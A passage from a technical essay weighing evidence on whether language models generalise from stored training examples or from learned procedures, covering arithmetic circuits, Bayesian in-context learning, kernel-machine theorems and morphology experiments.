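and let it vote for its own answer. About 34 training pairs share each answer, so the votes come out nearly proportional to the network's logits. But anyone who calculates these weights has already added $a$ and $b$, and consulting the other pairs then contributes nothing. The looser version of the training-context reading holds for this network, but only with a kernel that does all the work.

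Later research has revised the details. *On the geometry and topology of representations (2025)* describes a claim that such networks learn one of two circuits, called "Clock" and "Pizza", and a later analysis that found they all converge on one method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. All of these are procedures, but it is harder to say how much they tell us about language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on the same few thousand pairs, for 40,000 passes, and they warn that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

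### How language models add

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found that it adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, with one estimating the size of the sum and another determining the last digit. The paper compares parts of the last-digit path to lookup tables. One component responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Given 36 + 59, this component would supply the final 5. If the other path put the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 would fit both, so the model would not have to carry a digit. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method reveals only part of the model's computation.

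In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found an even more fragmented mechanism in four open models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic in the middle and later layers. (A neuron here is a key-value pair in a feed-forward layer.) When the model answers "226 − 68 =", one of these neurons responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. Other neurons respond to digit patterns, or to problems in which the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call this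 a "bag of heuristics" because the neurons' contributions add up in no particular order.

Neither mechanism looks up remembered problems. Whole numbers up to 1,000 allow about 500,000 subtractions with non-negative results, but Nikankin and colleagues studied only 3,200 neurons for each operation. A neuron that covers results from 150 to 180 contributes to thousands of problems, most of which probably never occurred in the training text. Claude's last-digit path does resemble a lookup table, but it needs at most 100 entries, each for a pair of digits rather than a passage of text. Both mechanisms also differ from the circle method, which uses the same few steps for every pair. Each heuristic covers only some problems, and the total is right only where enough heuristics overlap. Such a model could be reliable on some numbers and fail on others that are no harder for a person adding by columns.

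Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, the neurons sit in layers where the answer can already be read from the running vector, so copying their activations may simply have delivered the answer. Still, the overlap makes it unlikely that the models handle each format by recalling problems with similar wording.

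Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the running vector from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero reduced the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero left it at 86%.

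This mechanism has features of both a bag of heuristics and the circle method. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own circle. We could describe a neuron with period 2 as a heuristic for odd or even results, or as one term in a calculation with angles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding (2026)* calls the circuit a "truly general and reliable algorithm". "General" seems fair, given the range of questions that use the circuit, but "reliable" is harder to defend. Even for offsets of at most a year, the model answered only 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its errors were on questions where the count passed December. For many longer offsets, it found the right sum but gave the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition.

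### Inference about hidden causes

On the Bayesian view, a language model predicts by weighing hypotheses about what produced the text. A hypothesis might be that the text comes from a recipe, that its author is being sarcastic, or that a certain rule generates the examples in a list. For a context $c$ and hypotheses $h$, the probability of the next token $w$ is

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_h p(h \mid c)\; p(w \mid h, c)$$

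Here $p(h \mid c)$ is the probability of the hypothesis given the context, and $p(w \mid h, c)$ is the probability that $w$ comes next if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, $p(h \mid c)$ is proportional to $p(h)\,p(c \mid h)$, where $p(h)$ is how common such sources are and $p(c \mid h)$ is how probable the text so far is if the hypothesis is true.

The formula offers a natural explanation of how a model could answer the prompt that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues used, "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Suppose that one such list in a thousand follows the rule "add, then add one more", and that the rest are ordinary sums in which each answer has a 1% chance of being one too high. The probability of the unusual rule starts at 0.1%, rises to 9% after "1 + 3 = 5", and reaches 91% after "7 + 12 = 20". A model that reasoned this way would give 12 a probability of about 91%.

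Researchers developed this account to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The Stanford AI Lab applied it to GPT-3. Real documents tend to keep to one topic and format, so a model has to infer the hidden "concept" that runs through a document to predict its text. Given a list of examples, it infers the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified setting, as long as the examples' evidence for the right concept outweighs the misleading effect of the unnatural jumps between them. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly.

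Min and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with 12 models and 26 datasets. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, accuracy barely fell. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answers with random English words, reduced it by up to 16 percentage points. The models seem to use the examples more to identify a familiar task than to learn how to do it. This is also compatible with an exemplar theory, since a kernel that compares topic and format would give similar weights whether the answers were right or wrong. The Stanford AI Lab also counts in favour of its account the finding that GPT-J did better at arithmetic with numbers that were frequent in its training data. That fits an exemplar theory too, because more frequent numbers appear in more exemplars.

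The account explains less well how models learn tasks that no document contains. GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and in this task the pairing of inputs and answers did matter. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that a concept may consist of several parts, which the model can recombine. This makes the account more plausible but harder to test, because almost any behaviour fits some combination of parts.

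### Beliefs in the residual stream

With artificial text, researchers can specify the hidden cause exactly and then check whether the model represents beliefs about it. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. A simple one repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1 cannot tell whether it was the fixed 1 or a random one. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so they should assign probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next. If they then see a second 1, they know that it was the random digit and that 0 comes next.

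When there are three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, chose a process for which the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the process's tokens and recorded its 64-entry running vector at the last layer. They used linear regression to look for a flat projection of these vectors that matched the observer's beliefs. The projection closely resembled the predicted fractal, though the detail was missing early in training. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and texts, the regression placed every vector at the centre of the triangle.

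This shows that the beliefs can be read from the vectors, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses them to predict. Each hidden state in this process favours a different token, so the three next-token probabilities already determine the three beliefs. Any accurate predictor would therefore contain the information needed to draw the fractal, however it made its predictions. Processes in which different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction provide a better test. Shai and colleagues mention experiments in which the structure was spread across earlier layers and poorly represented in the last one. They suggest that such a network tracks distinctions that matter for later tokens and drops them when it predicts the next one. They did not test whether the network updates its beliefs as the theory requires, and all their processes were tiny compared with natural language.

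### What goes into the sum

The Bayesian formula is also a weighted average, since the probabilities of the hypotheses are never negative and add up to one. The strict version of the training-context reading is even a special case of it. Let the hypothesis $h_i$ be that the current text will continue exactly as training context $i$ did. Then $p(w \mid h_i, c)$ is 1 for the token $w_i$ and 0 for every other token. If we also set

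$$p(h_i \mid c) = \frac{K(c, c_i)}{\sum_j K(c, c_j)}$$

the Bayesian formula becomes the similarity-weighted sum over remembered contexts. So the dispute is partly about what the model adds up: exemplars or more general hypotheses.

The choice of hypotheses affects the predictions. The hypothesis "add, then add one more" predicts 8,218 for 8,214 + 3, even if 8,218 never followed anything similar in training. It also makes many training passages interchangeable, because any of them could have taught the model the same hypothesis. But the formula doesn't specify how the model computes $p(w \mid h, c)$. Under this hypothesis, computing it requires addition, so a Bayesian can also believe that the model has learned procedures.

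### Tables of shallow circuits

In a mixed view, found mostly in informal discussion, a language model is a huge table of small circuits. A prompt activates the circuits whose patterns it matches, each circuit does a short computation across a few layers, and the results add up in the residual stream. The model thus selects circuits by similarity, as in a lookup, but it retrieves a computation instead of a remembered continuation. The bag of heuristics is the best evidence for this view.

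However, a shallow circuit can still handle a wide range of inputs. The modular-addition network has a single layer and handles every pair, and the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, all in one layer, are used for several kinds of question. Shallow circuits can also build on one another, because later layers use the output of earlier ones and each generated token becomes part of the next input. Computers are similarly built from logic gates that each do very little. To know what a model made of shallow circuits can do, we would also need to know how freely the circuits combine.

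*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs (2026)* makes a related claim, about behaviour alone, that a model succeeds at a task if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks and fails otherwise. If so, a task's rarity should matter more, relative to its difficulty, for models than for people. One could test this by changing the rules of chess slightly and seeing whether models lose more of their skill than human players do. As with the kernel, someone has to define "sufficiently similar" before seeing the results. If two tasks count as similar whenever the same circuit handles both, then "six months after August" is similar to "6 + 8 =", and no result could contradict the theory.

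## Whether a theorem about gradient descent already proves the claim

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to guarantee that models predict by similarity to their training examples, which would make experiments unnecessary. The theorem covers models of any architecture, including transformers, trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. If the training steps are vanishingly small, the trained model's output equals its output before training plus a sum over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the new input. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are effectively a "superposition of the training examples", and he doubts the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data.

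The proof is short, and its critics accept the algebra. They disagree with Domingos about what it reveals.

### From one training step to a sum over examples

Each step of gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. A step that corrects the output for one input usually changes the outputs for other inputs too, because they depend on the same weights. The tangent kernel measures this side effect. For a model $f_w$ with weights $w$, it is

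$$K_w(x, x') = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x')$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ lists how strongly the output for $x$ responds to each weight. If the dot product is large and positive, then raising the output for $x'$ also raises the output for $x$. If it is zero, learning about $x'$ has no effect on $x$. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel over the whole course of training, from time 0 to time $T$:

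$$K_{\text{path}}(x, x') = \int_0^T K_{w(t)}(x, x')\, dt$$

To derive the theorem, let $r_i$ be the correction that training example $i$ calls for, which is minus the derivative of its loss with respect to the model's output. If the loss is half the squared error, $r_i$ is the residual, the correct answer minus the model's current answer. With vanishing steps, the weights move along a smooth curve:

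$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_i r_i(t)\, \nabla_w f_w(x_i)$$

By the chain rule, the output for a new input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_w(x)}{dt} = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_i r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)$$

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \int_0^T r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt$$

Domingos then multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel. The result has the form $b + \sum_i a_i K_{\text{path}}(x, x_i)$, where $b$ is the untrained model's output and $a_i$ is an average of the corrections for example $i$. A model of this form is a kernel machine. An ordinary kernel machine stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them. On Domingos's account, a neural network instead holds all of its training examples together in its weights.

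Examples contribute corrections to this sum rather than answers. In a language model, the correction to the logit of the true next token is one minus the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives "tea" a 10% probability after "made a pot of", the correction is 0.9, and at 95% it is 0.05. The other tokens get negative corrections. Because a language model has one output per token, its kernel is a table with an entry for each pair of tokens. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) works out this version. The first-step formula from Im and colleagues has the same structure, with a kernel that depends only on whether two contexts end in the same token.

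The theorem therefore supports the looser version of the training-context reading, in which weights can be negative and the sum is over scores instead of probabilities, but not the strict version.

### A rule that is also a weighted sum

A model with a single weight shows how little this may settle. Let the model be $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, and train it on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) to reduce half the summed squared error. The weight changes at the rate

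$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (2 - w)\cdot 1 + (4 - 2w)\cdot 2 = 10 - 5w$$

so $w(t) = 2(1 - e^{-5t})$, which approaches 2. The residuals shrink as $2e^{-5t}$ and $4e^{-5t}$, and over the whole of training they add up to 0.4 and 0.8. The gradient of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the tangent kernel is simply $x \cdot x'$.

| Training point | Residual, summed over training | Kernel with input x | Contribution | Contribution at x = 3 |
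|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | x | 0.4x | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 0.8 | 2x | 1.6x | 4.8 |
| Total | | | 2x | 6 |

At $x = 3$ the model outputs 6, which is larger than both training answers, 2 and 4. A weighted sum of those answers can reach 6 because the contributions grow with $x$, whereas a weighted average can't exceed 4. The sum is always double the input, so a program that stored only the multiplier 2 would give the same outputs as one that stored both examples and added up their contributions. We therefore couldn't tell from the outputs alone which program we had.

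The contributions also don't measure how much the answer depends on each example. In the table, (1, 2) contributes 1.2 to the answer at $x = 3$, but if we remove it and train on (2, 4) alone, the weight still ends at 2 and the answer is still 6.

The contributions can even keep changing after the model has stopped learning. If the second point is instead (2, 5), no line through the origin fits both points. Training settles at $w = 2.4$, where the two corrections cancel without being zero. The contributions are about −3.5x and 5.9x at time 10, and about −39.5x and 41.9x at time 100, but the prediction is 2.4x both times. Text is more like this second example, since the same words often have different continuations and no model can predict all of them with certainty.

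### What the formula leaves open

Domingos notes that his coefficients $a_i$ depend on the new input, whereas those of an ordinary kernel machine are fixed once training ends. The difference matters because we could write almost any function in this form if the coefficients could vary freely with the input. Courtois and colleagues suggest stopping the derivation one line earlier, before Domingos multiplies and divides by the path kernel. The corrections $r_i(t)$ then don't depend on the new input, and at each moment the model's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. But this gives a separate kernel for each moment of training instead of a single measure of similarity.

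The theorem also doesn't specify the similarities in advance. To calculate them, we need the model's parameters at every stage of training and the gradient for the new input at each stage. The path kernel is less arbitrary than weights picked to fit a particular prediction, but the sum still matches the model's output whatever that output is.

The most damaging objection is that the formula holds equally well for a network that has learned an algorithm. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network by plain gradient descent on 1,024 strings of 64 digits, all zeros except for two ones. The network had to tell whether the middle position lay between the ones. Simply comparing strings can't solve this task, since two strings equally close to a third can have different answers. After training, the network answered correctly on all 2,016 possible strings. Courtois and colleagues describe this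 as an optimal algorithm, although we can't tell from perfect answers how the network computes them. A similar formula exists for the modular-addition network, whose procedure we do know.

Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos, largely because of failures in harder tasks. They trained a larger network on 10,000 images to fill in shapes from their outlines. It was almost perfect on similar shapes, but on a much more complicated one its answer overlapped the correct area by only 51%. A simple algorithm could have filled in both kinds, so the network had evidently not learned that algorithm. The experiment supports this conclusion, but the theorem doesn't, because it applies equally to the network that answered every string correctly.

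### Finite steps and modern optimisers

Real training takes steps of finite size, which introduces an error into Domingos's formula. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error. During each step, the weights move along a straight line from their old values to their new ones. Gradient descent calculates the training examples' gradients only at the start of the step, so Bell and colleagues hold those fixed and average the gradient for the new input along the line. Summing the results over all steps reproduces the trained model exactly.

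In general, this is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. Bell and colleagues can merge them into one if the untrained model gives the same output for every input and the derivative of the loss stays constant. They meet the first condition by starting with zeros in the final layer, and the second by treating the logarithm of the predicted probability as the model's output. The loss is then minus this output for the correct class, so its derivative is always −1. But this only moves the errors into the kernel, because the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one.

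In a test with three clusters of artificial points, the formula matched a small network's output to within rounding error. For handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues had to divide each training step into 200 parts to get a close match. The approximation from earlier work, which uses one part, was visibly off. They also note that another route between the same two sets of weights would give a different, equally valid kernel machine with the same outputs. Even perfect agreement therefore doesn't single out one measure of similarity.

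The contributions of individual examples did not decrease with distance from the new input. Bell and colleagues suggest that a network mostly uses broad collections of data to learn a transformation of its inputs that makes the remaining calculation trivial. This fits poorly with the idea that a prediction depends on a few remembered cases, although their networks were tiny.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to training with random batches of data and to momentum, RMSprop and Adam, three widely used variants of gradient descent. Momentum carries earlier corrections forward with fading strength. RMSprop and Adam rescale the directions in which the gradients are compared. In each case, the model's expected output is still a sum over training examples, plus an error that shrinks with the step size.

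"Expected" here means averaged over the random choice of batches, so the formula does not describe any single trained model exactly. The proof also requires a smooth network, which rules out the maximum in the original feed-forward layers. For Adam, it assumes that certain settings change with the step size, although people normally keep them constant. These gaps seem unlikely to matter much for the debate, because even if the formula were exact for every language model, it would be compatible with a learned procedure.

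### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that the theorem was never meant to rule out good performance. Domingos points out that inputs with similar gradients need not be similar themselves. For example, the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart, yet they are close in gradient space. So a model could treat an unfamiliar problem as similar to familiar ones because it uses the same weights to solve them. He also thinks the theorem helps explain why networks sometimes reproduce training examples and why small changes to an input can make them fail.

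Guo and colleagues call their version of this view "feature-space memory". During training, the network's gradients store information from the examples, and prediction retrieves it by similarity. They show that this similarity becomes more useful as a network learns. In one experiment, they trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside it. Before training, the 100 training points most similar to a given point came from both classes. After training, most of them belonged to the same class as that point.

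This view has some content beyond the algebra, because ordinary gradient descent can change weights only in directions that the training examples supply. Guo and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to learn $y = 2x + 1$ from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One of its six units is active only for inputs above 2, so training never adjusts it. On those larger inputs, the unit adds its untrained output to the prediction, and the network does worse than one in which training adjusts all six units.

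But a network that learns a procedure faces the same limit. Training the model $y = wx$ on inputs of 1 and 2 adjusts its only weight, and the model then handles 3 or 3,000 equally well. We can't tell whether an input is unfamiliar in the relevant sense without knowing how the network uses its weights.

Domingos's theorem concerns similarity between training examples and a new input. It does not show whether a network matches roles when it calculates its output. Domingos does not claim that path kernels cover every kind of analogy, and he lists Gentner's structure mapping among the techniques that may help build systems with better representations.

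### Fixed kernels and changing kernels

The theorem would be more informative if someone could fix the kernel before training and if the weights then concentrated on a few examples. With a kernel fixed in advance, the sum could be wrong. Concentrated weights would help distinguish remembered cases from a rule. It would make sense to explain a prediction by three passages out of a billion if they accounted for most of it, but if millions of passages contributed a little each, it would be more natural to say that the model had learned something they share.

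A fixed kernel alone does not show that a model predicts by analogy. In the model $y = wx$, we know the kernel $x \cdot x'$ before training, yet the model still learns a rule. A claim that the weight is concentrated on certain examples would also need support from tests showing that removing those supposedly important examples changes the prediction. Influence functions can estimate such changes without retraining.

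Some networks do have nearly fixed kernels. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the tangent kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks set up in the standard way. So many weights contribute to the output that each barely has to move, and such small movements leave the gradients almost unchanged. Researchers call this the lazy regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how proofs in this area assume a stable kernel, show that the weights then move very little, and use that small movement to justify the assumption.

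In the lazy regime, we can use Domingos's sum to predict what the trained network will do without training it. We calculate the kernel from the untrained network and find the coefficients that fit the training answers. For squared error, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights depend only on the inputs and the starting kernel. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes such networks as linear models that combine random features.

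In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, training changes the kernel. Consider a model with two inputs and one hidden unit, whose output is $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$. Its tangent kernel is

$$K(x, x') = v^2(x_1x_1' + x_2x_2') + (u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)(u_1x_1' + u_2x_2')$$

Suppose training starts from $v = 0.1$ and $u_1 = u_2 = 0$. The kernel is then $0.01(x_1x_1' + x_2x_2')$, which treats the two inputs equally. If the correct answer is always $x_1$, and $x_2$ is unrelated noise, training brings $v$ and $u_1$ to about 1 and leaves $u_2$ at 0. The kernel becomes roughly $2x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$, so the useful input now counts twice as much as the noise. The training answers have changed how the kernel measures similarity, and an explanation of the model's predictions has to include this change, which we could not have worked out from the starting kernel alone.

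Roberts and Yaida argue that networks of finite width "are not kernel methods", because their kernels learn from the data. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the fixed-kernel theory must be missing the main point of deep learning if nothing that happens inside the network affects how it learns. Researchers disagree somewhat about the terms, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition of features under which even lazy networks have features that evolve during training.

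A single network can also go through both regimes in turn. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), several recent accounts of grokking describe a delayed move from kernel-like training to feature learning. If those accounts are right, these networks memorise answers while the kernel is fixed and find the general solution when it changes. A changing kernel is not always necessary for learning a rule, since the straight-line model learns one with a kernel that never changes.

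The evidence about large language models is less direct. Courtois, Bell, Guo and their colleagues tested small networks on points, shapes, digit strings or images, but not on text. In a language model, the gradient with respect to the last matrix contains the final residual-stream vector, so the tangent kernel includes the dot product of the final vectors for two contexts. If the kernel had stayed fixed, these dot products would be about the same as in an untrained model with random weights, and it would be hard to explain why trained models have components as specialised as the 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The kernel therefore very probably changes a great deal over the whole of training.

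Pythia-1.4B drifts away from the theory of Im and colleagues early in training, which suggests the same thing, although they did not measure the kernel. The kernel could still stabilize later. If it did, researchers could freeze it at an intermediate checkpoint and predict how further training on a given text would change the model's answers.

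## Whether answers to unfamiliar cases follow stored examples or rules

The theorem about gradient descent is compatible with both remembered examples and learned rules, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how models handle unfamiliar cases like invented words. As with past tenses in "-ed", regular words can't distinguish the two explanations, because a rule and remembered examples would both turn the made-up adjective "friquish" into "friquishness". A useful test needs words for which the remembered examples support different answers.

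### Nouns from invented adjectives

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, found such words among English nouns in -ity and -ness. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and adjectives in -ish take -ness. Those in -ive and -ous vary: we say "sensitivity" but "aggressiveness", and "curiosity" but "nervousness". Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. They fitted two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile and checked which one better predicted GPT-J's choices:

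- The *rule model*, called the Minimal Generalization Learner, looks for sounds that words with the same ending share and merges what it finds into increasingly general rules. Each rule has a reliability score, which depends on how often the rule holds and how many words it covers. For a new word, the model applies the most reliable rule that fits.
- The *exemplar model* is the Generalized Context Model, with -ity and -ness as its two categories.

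Each model came in two versions. The unweighted version counted every distinct noun once, while the frequency-weighted version counted every occurrence, so common nouns had more influence.

For each of the four adjective endings, a program generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two nouns, for example "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness". They used 12 prompts, ranging from the single word "Noun:" to an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun, and averaged the results. The table shows how often each simple model made the same choice as GPT-J. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

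| Adjective ending | Rules, unweighted | Rules, frequency-weighted | Exemplars, unweighted | Exemplars, frequency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For -able and -ish, all four versions always chose the usual ending, so their scores are identical. They scored 89.3% on -able because GPT-J chose -ness for about one in nine of those words. For -ive and -ous, the rule and exemplar models often disagreed, and the frequency-weighted exemplar model came closest to GPT-J.

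The models make different predictions for the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule model predict "pepulativity", because they apply a reliable rule that adds -ity after "-tive". The unweighted exemplar model makes the same prediction because most of the similar words take -ity. Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in -ity and 27 have one in -ness. But "manipulative" is especially close to "pepulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The frequency-weighted exemplar model therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

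Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms such nouns by analogy, but the scores support this less firmly than the example suggests. For -ive, the frequency-weighted exemplar model leads the frequency-weighted rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, which is not statistically significant. For -ous, its lead over all the other versions is significant, so the evidence against rules comes largely from 50 invented words with that ending.

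The exemplar model's lead also depends on weighting words by how often they occur. Without this weighting, the rule model matches GPT-J slightly better than the exemplar model for both variable endings. The results therefore support the claims that GPT-J uses exemplars and that frequent words count more when taken together, but give little support to the exemplar claim by itself.

Even the best model fails to match about 30% of GPT-J's choices for the variable endings. Some mismatches are unavoidable, because GPT-J's choice can change with the prompt while the exemplar model gives one answer per word. The exemplar model also compares only the forms of words, whereas GPT-J's choice can depend on their meaning. A better exemplar model might close part of the gap, but so might a better rule model, since the one in this test uses only one rule at a time. If it combined several rules, a narrow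 one for adjectives in "-pulative" might also produce "pepulativeness", though a rule that narrow is not much different from a few similar examples.

### Frequency effects in regular words

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and examples for variable ones, as some psychologists believe people do. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues switched to real nouns and included adjectives with six more endings, such as -less and -ing. They selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun, for example by comparing the log-probability of "selfishness" with that of "selfishity".

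GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when the noun occurs more than 100 times in the Pile than when it occurs at most ten times. This held for every ending and prompt, even for endings that almost always take -ness. The relative difference was larger for endings where -ity and -ness compete more, and the degree of competition accounted for 75% of the variation. Many linguists assume that people do not store regular forms, because a rule can produce them when needed. If GPT-J worked this way, its preference should have been equally strong for common and rare nouns.

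This is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual nouns, including regular ones. In a further test with 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, it preferred the more frequent of the two nouns 89.5% of the time. But GPT-J could store "selfishness" without using it to form "friquishness". Hofmann and colleagues mention that language models may memorise examples but generalise only by rules, and the frequency effect does not rule this out. Training encourages a model to learn how common a word is however the model generalises, because that helps it predict text.

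A graded rule combined with memory could produce the same pattern. Suppose a rule adds 5 to the log-odds of -ness for every adjective in -ish, and memory of a frequent noun adds another 2. "Friquish" then gets 5 and "selfish" gets 7, although no remembered noun has influenced the score for "friquish". If the rule for a less regular ending adds only 2, memory of a frequent noun raises the total from 2 to 4, an increase of 100%, compared with 40% for -ish. Since Hofmann and colleagues measured relative increases, this model would also show larger frequency effects for less regular endings.

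### GPT-4 and human speakers

GPT-J was already an old model when the study came out, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They had no access to its probabilities, so they asked it to choose between the two nouns. According to their 2024 preprint, the frequency-weighted exemplar model matched 80% of its choices for -ous and 50% for -ive, compared with 76% and 48% for the frequency-weighted rule model. The exemplar model's leads were only two words and one word, and neither model did better than chance for -ive. GPT-4's training text is also secret, so the researchers trained both simple models on the Pile instead. The GPT-4 results therefore do not fully support the headline of the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*.

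The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The unweighted exemplar model matched the majority's choice for 76% of the -ive words and 64% of the -ous words, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J and 44% and 40% for GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from distinct words, while language models are influenced by how often each word occurs. However, the speakers barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 11 judgements per word, the majority choice could easily have been different for many of the words.

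A second comparison has a different weakness, which is that it relies on probability, a questionable measure of familiarity. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J gave words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. A good predictor of text should give a rare word a low probability even when readers easily recognise its parts.

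As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the GPT-J study or a reply to it. But two related studies tested other models on different kinds of unfamiliar material.

### Articles and unfamiliar phrases

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined how Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 choose between "a" and "an". The researchers constructed artificial token vectors rather than inventing spellings. The vectors' average cosine similarity with the nearest real token was only 0.17 to 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for real words. The researchers varied the vectors between a reference point for words beginning with a consonant and one for words beginning with a vowel. Almost all of the 500 vectors led to "a" near the consonant point, and most led to "an" near the vowel point.

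Overall resemblance to a few stored words cannot easily explain this, since the artificial vectors did not closely resemble any. But the choice between "a" and "an" is regular, and an exemplar model that compared only the first sounds of words would behave the same way.

The evidence against simple analogy is stronger for unfamiliar phrases. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) studied questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Someone who knows that a counterfeit watch is still a watch could infer by analogy that a counterfeit scarf is probably still a scarf, or they could work out the answer from what "counterfeit" and "scarf" mean. Earlier research had collected human ratings for 798 phrases, 180 of which never occur in C4, a large collection of web text.

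Ross and colleagues built an analogy model that stores the ratings of 279 common phrases and rates a new phrase using up to five of the most similar ones. On the 180 unseen phrases, the ratings from the best version of the analogy model diverged from human ratings by 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. The two models also tended to do badly on different phrases, as the analogy model's divergence on a phrase explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's.

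One of the analogy model's failures was "homemade money". Nearly all the stored phrases with "homemade" describe things that really are what the noun says, so they provided little basis for predicting that homemade money is not money. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have lacked suitable comparisons. A larger memory might have supplied them, and Llama had learned from vastly more than 279 phrases. Using Llama's own vectors to measure similarity hardly helped, so the choice of kernel was probably not the main problem. The study counts against this simple form of analogy but leaves open whether a sum over Llama's full training text would do better.

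### Coloured shapes and partial exposure

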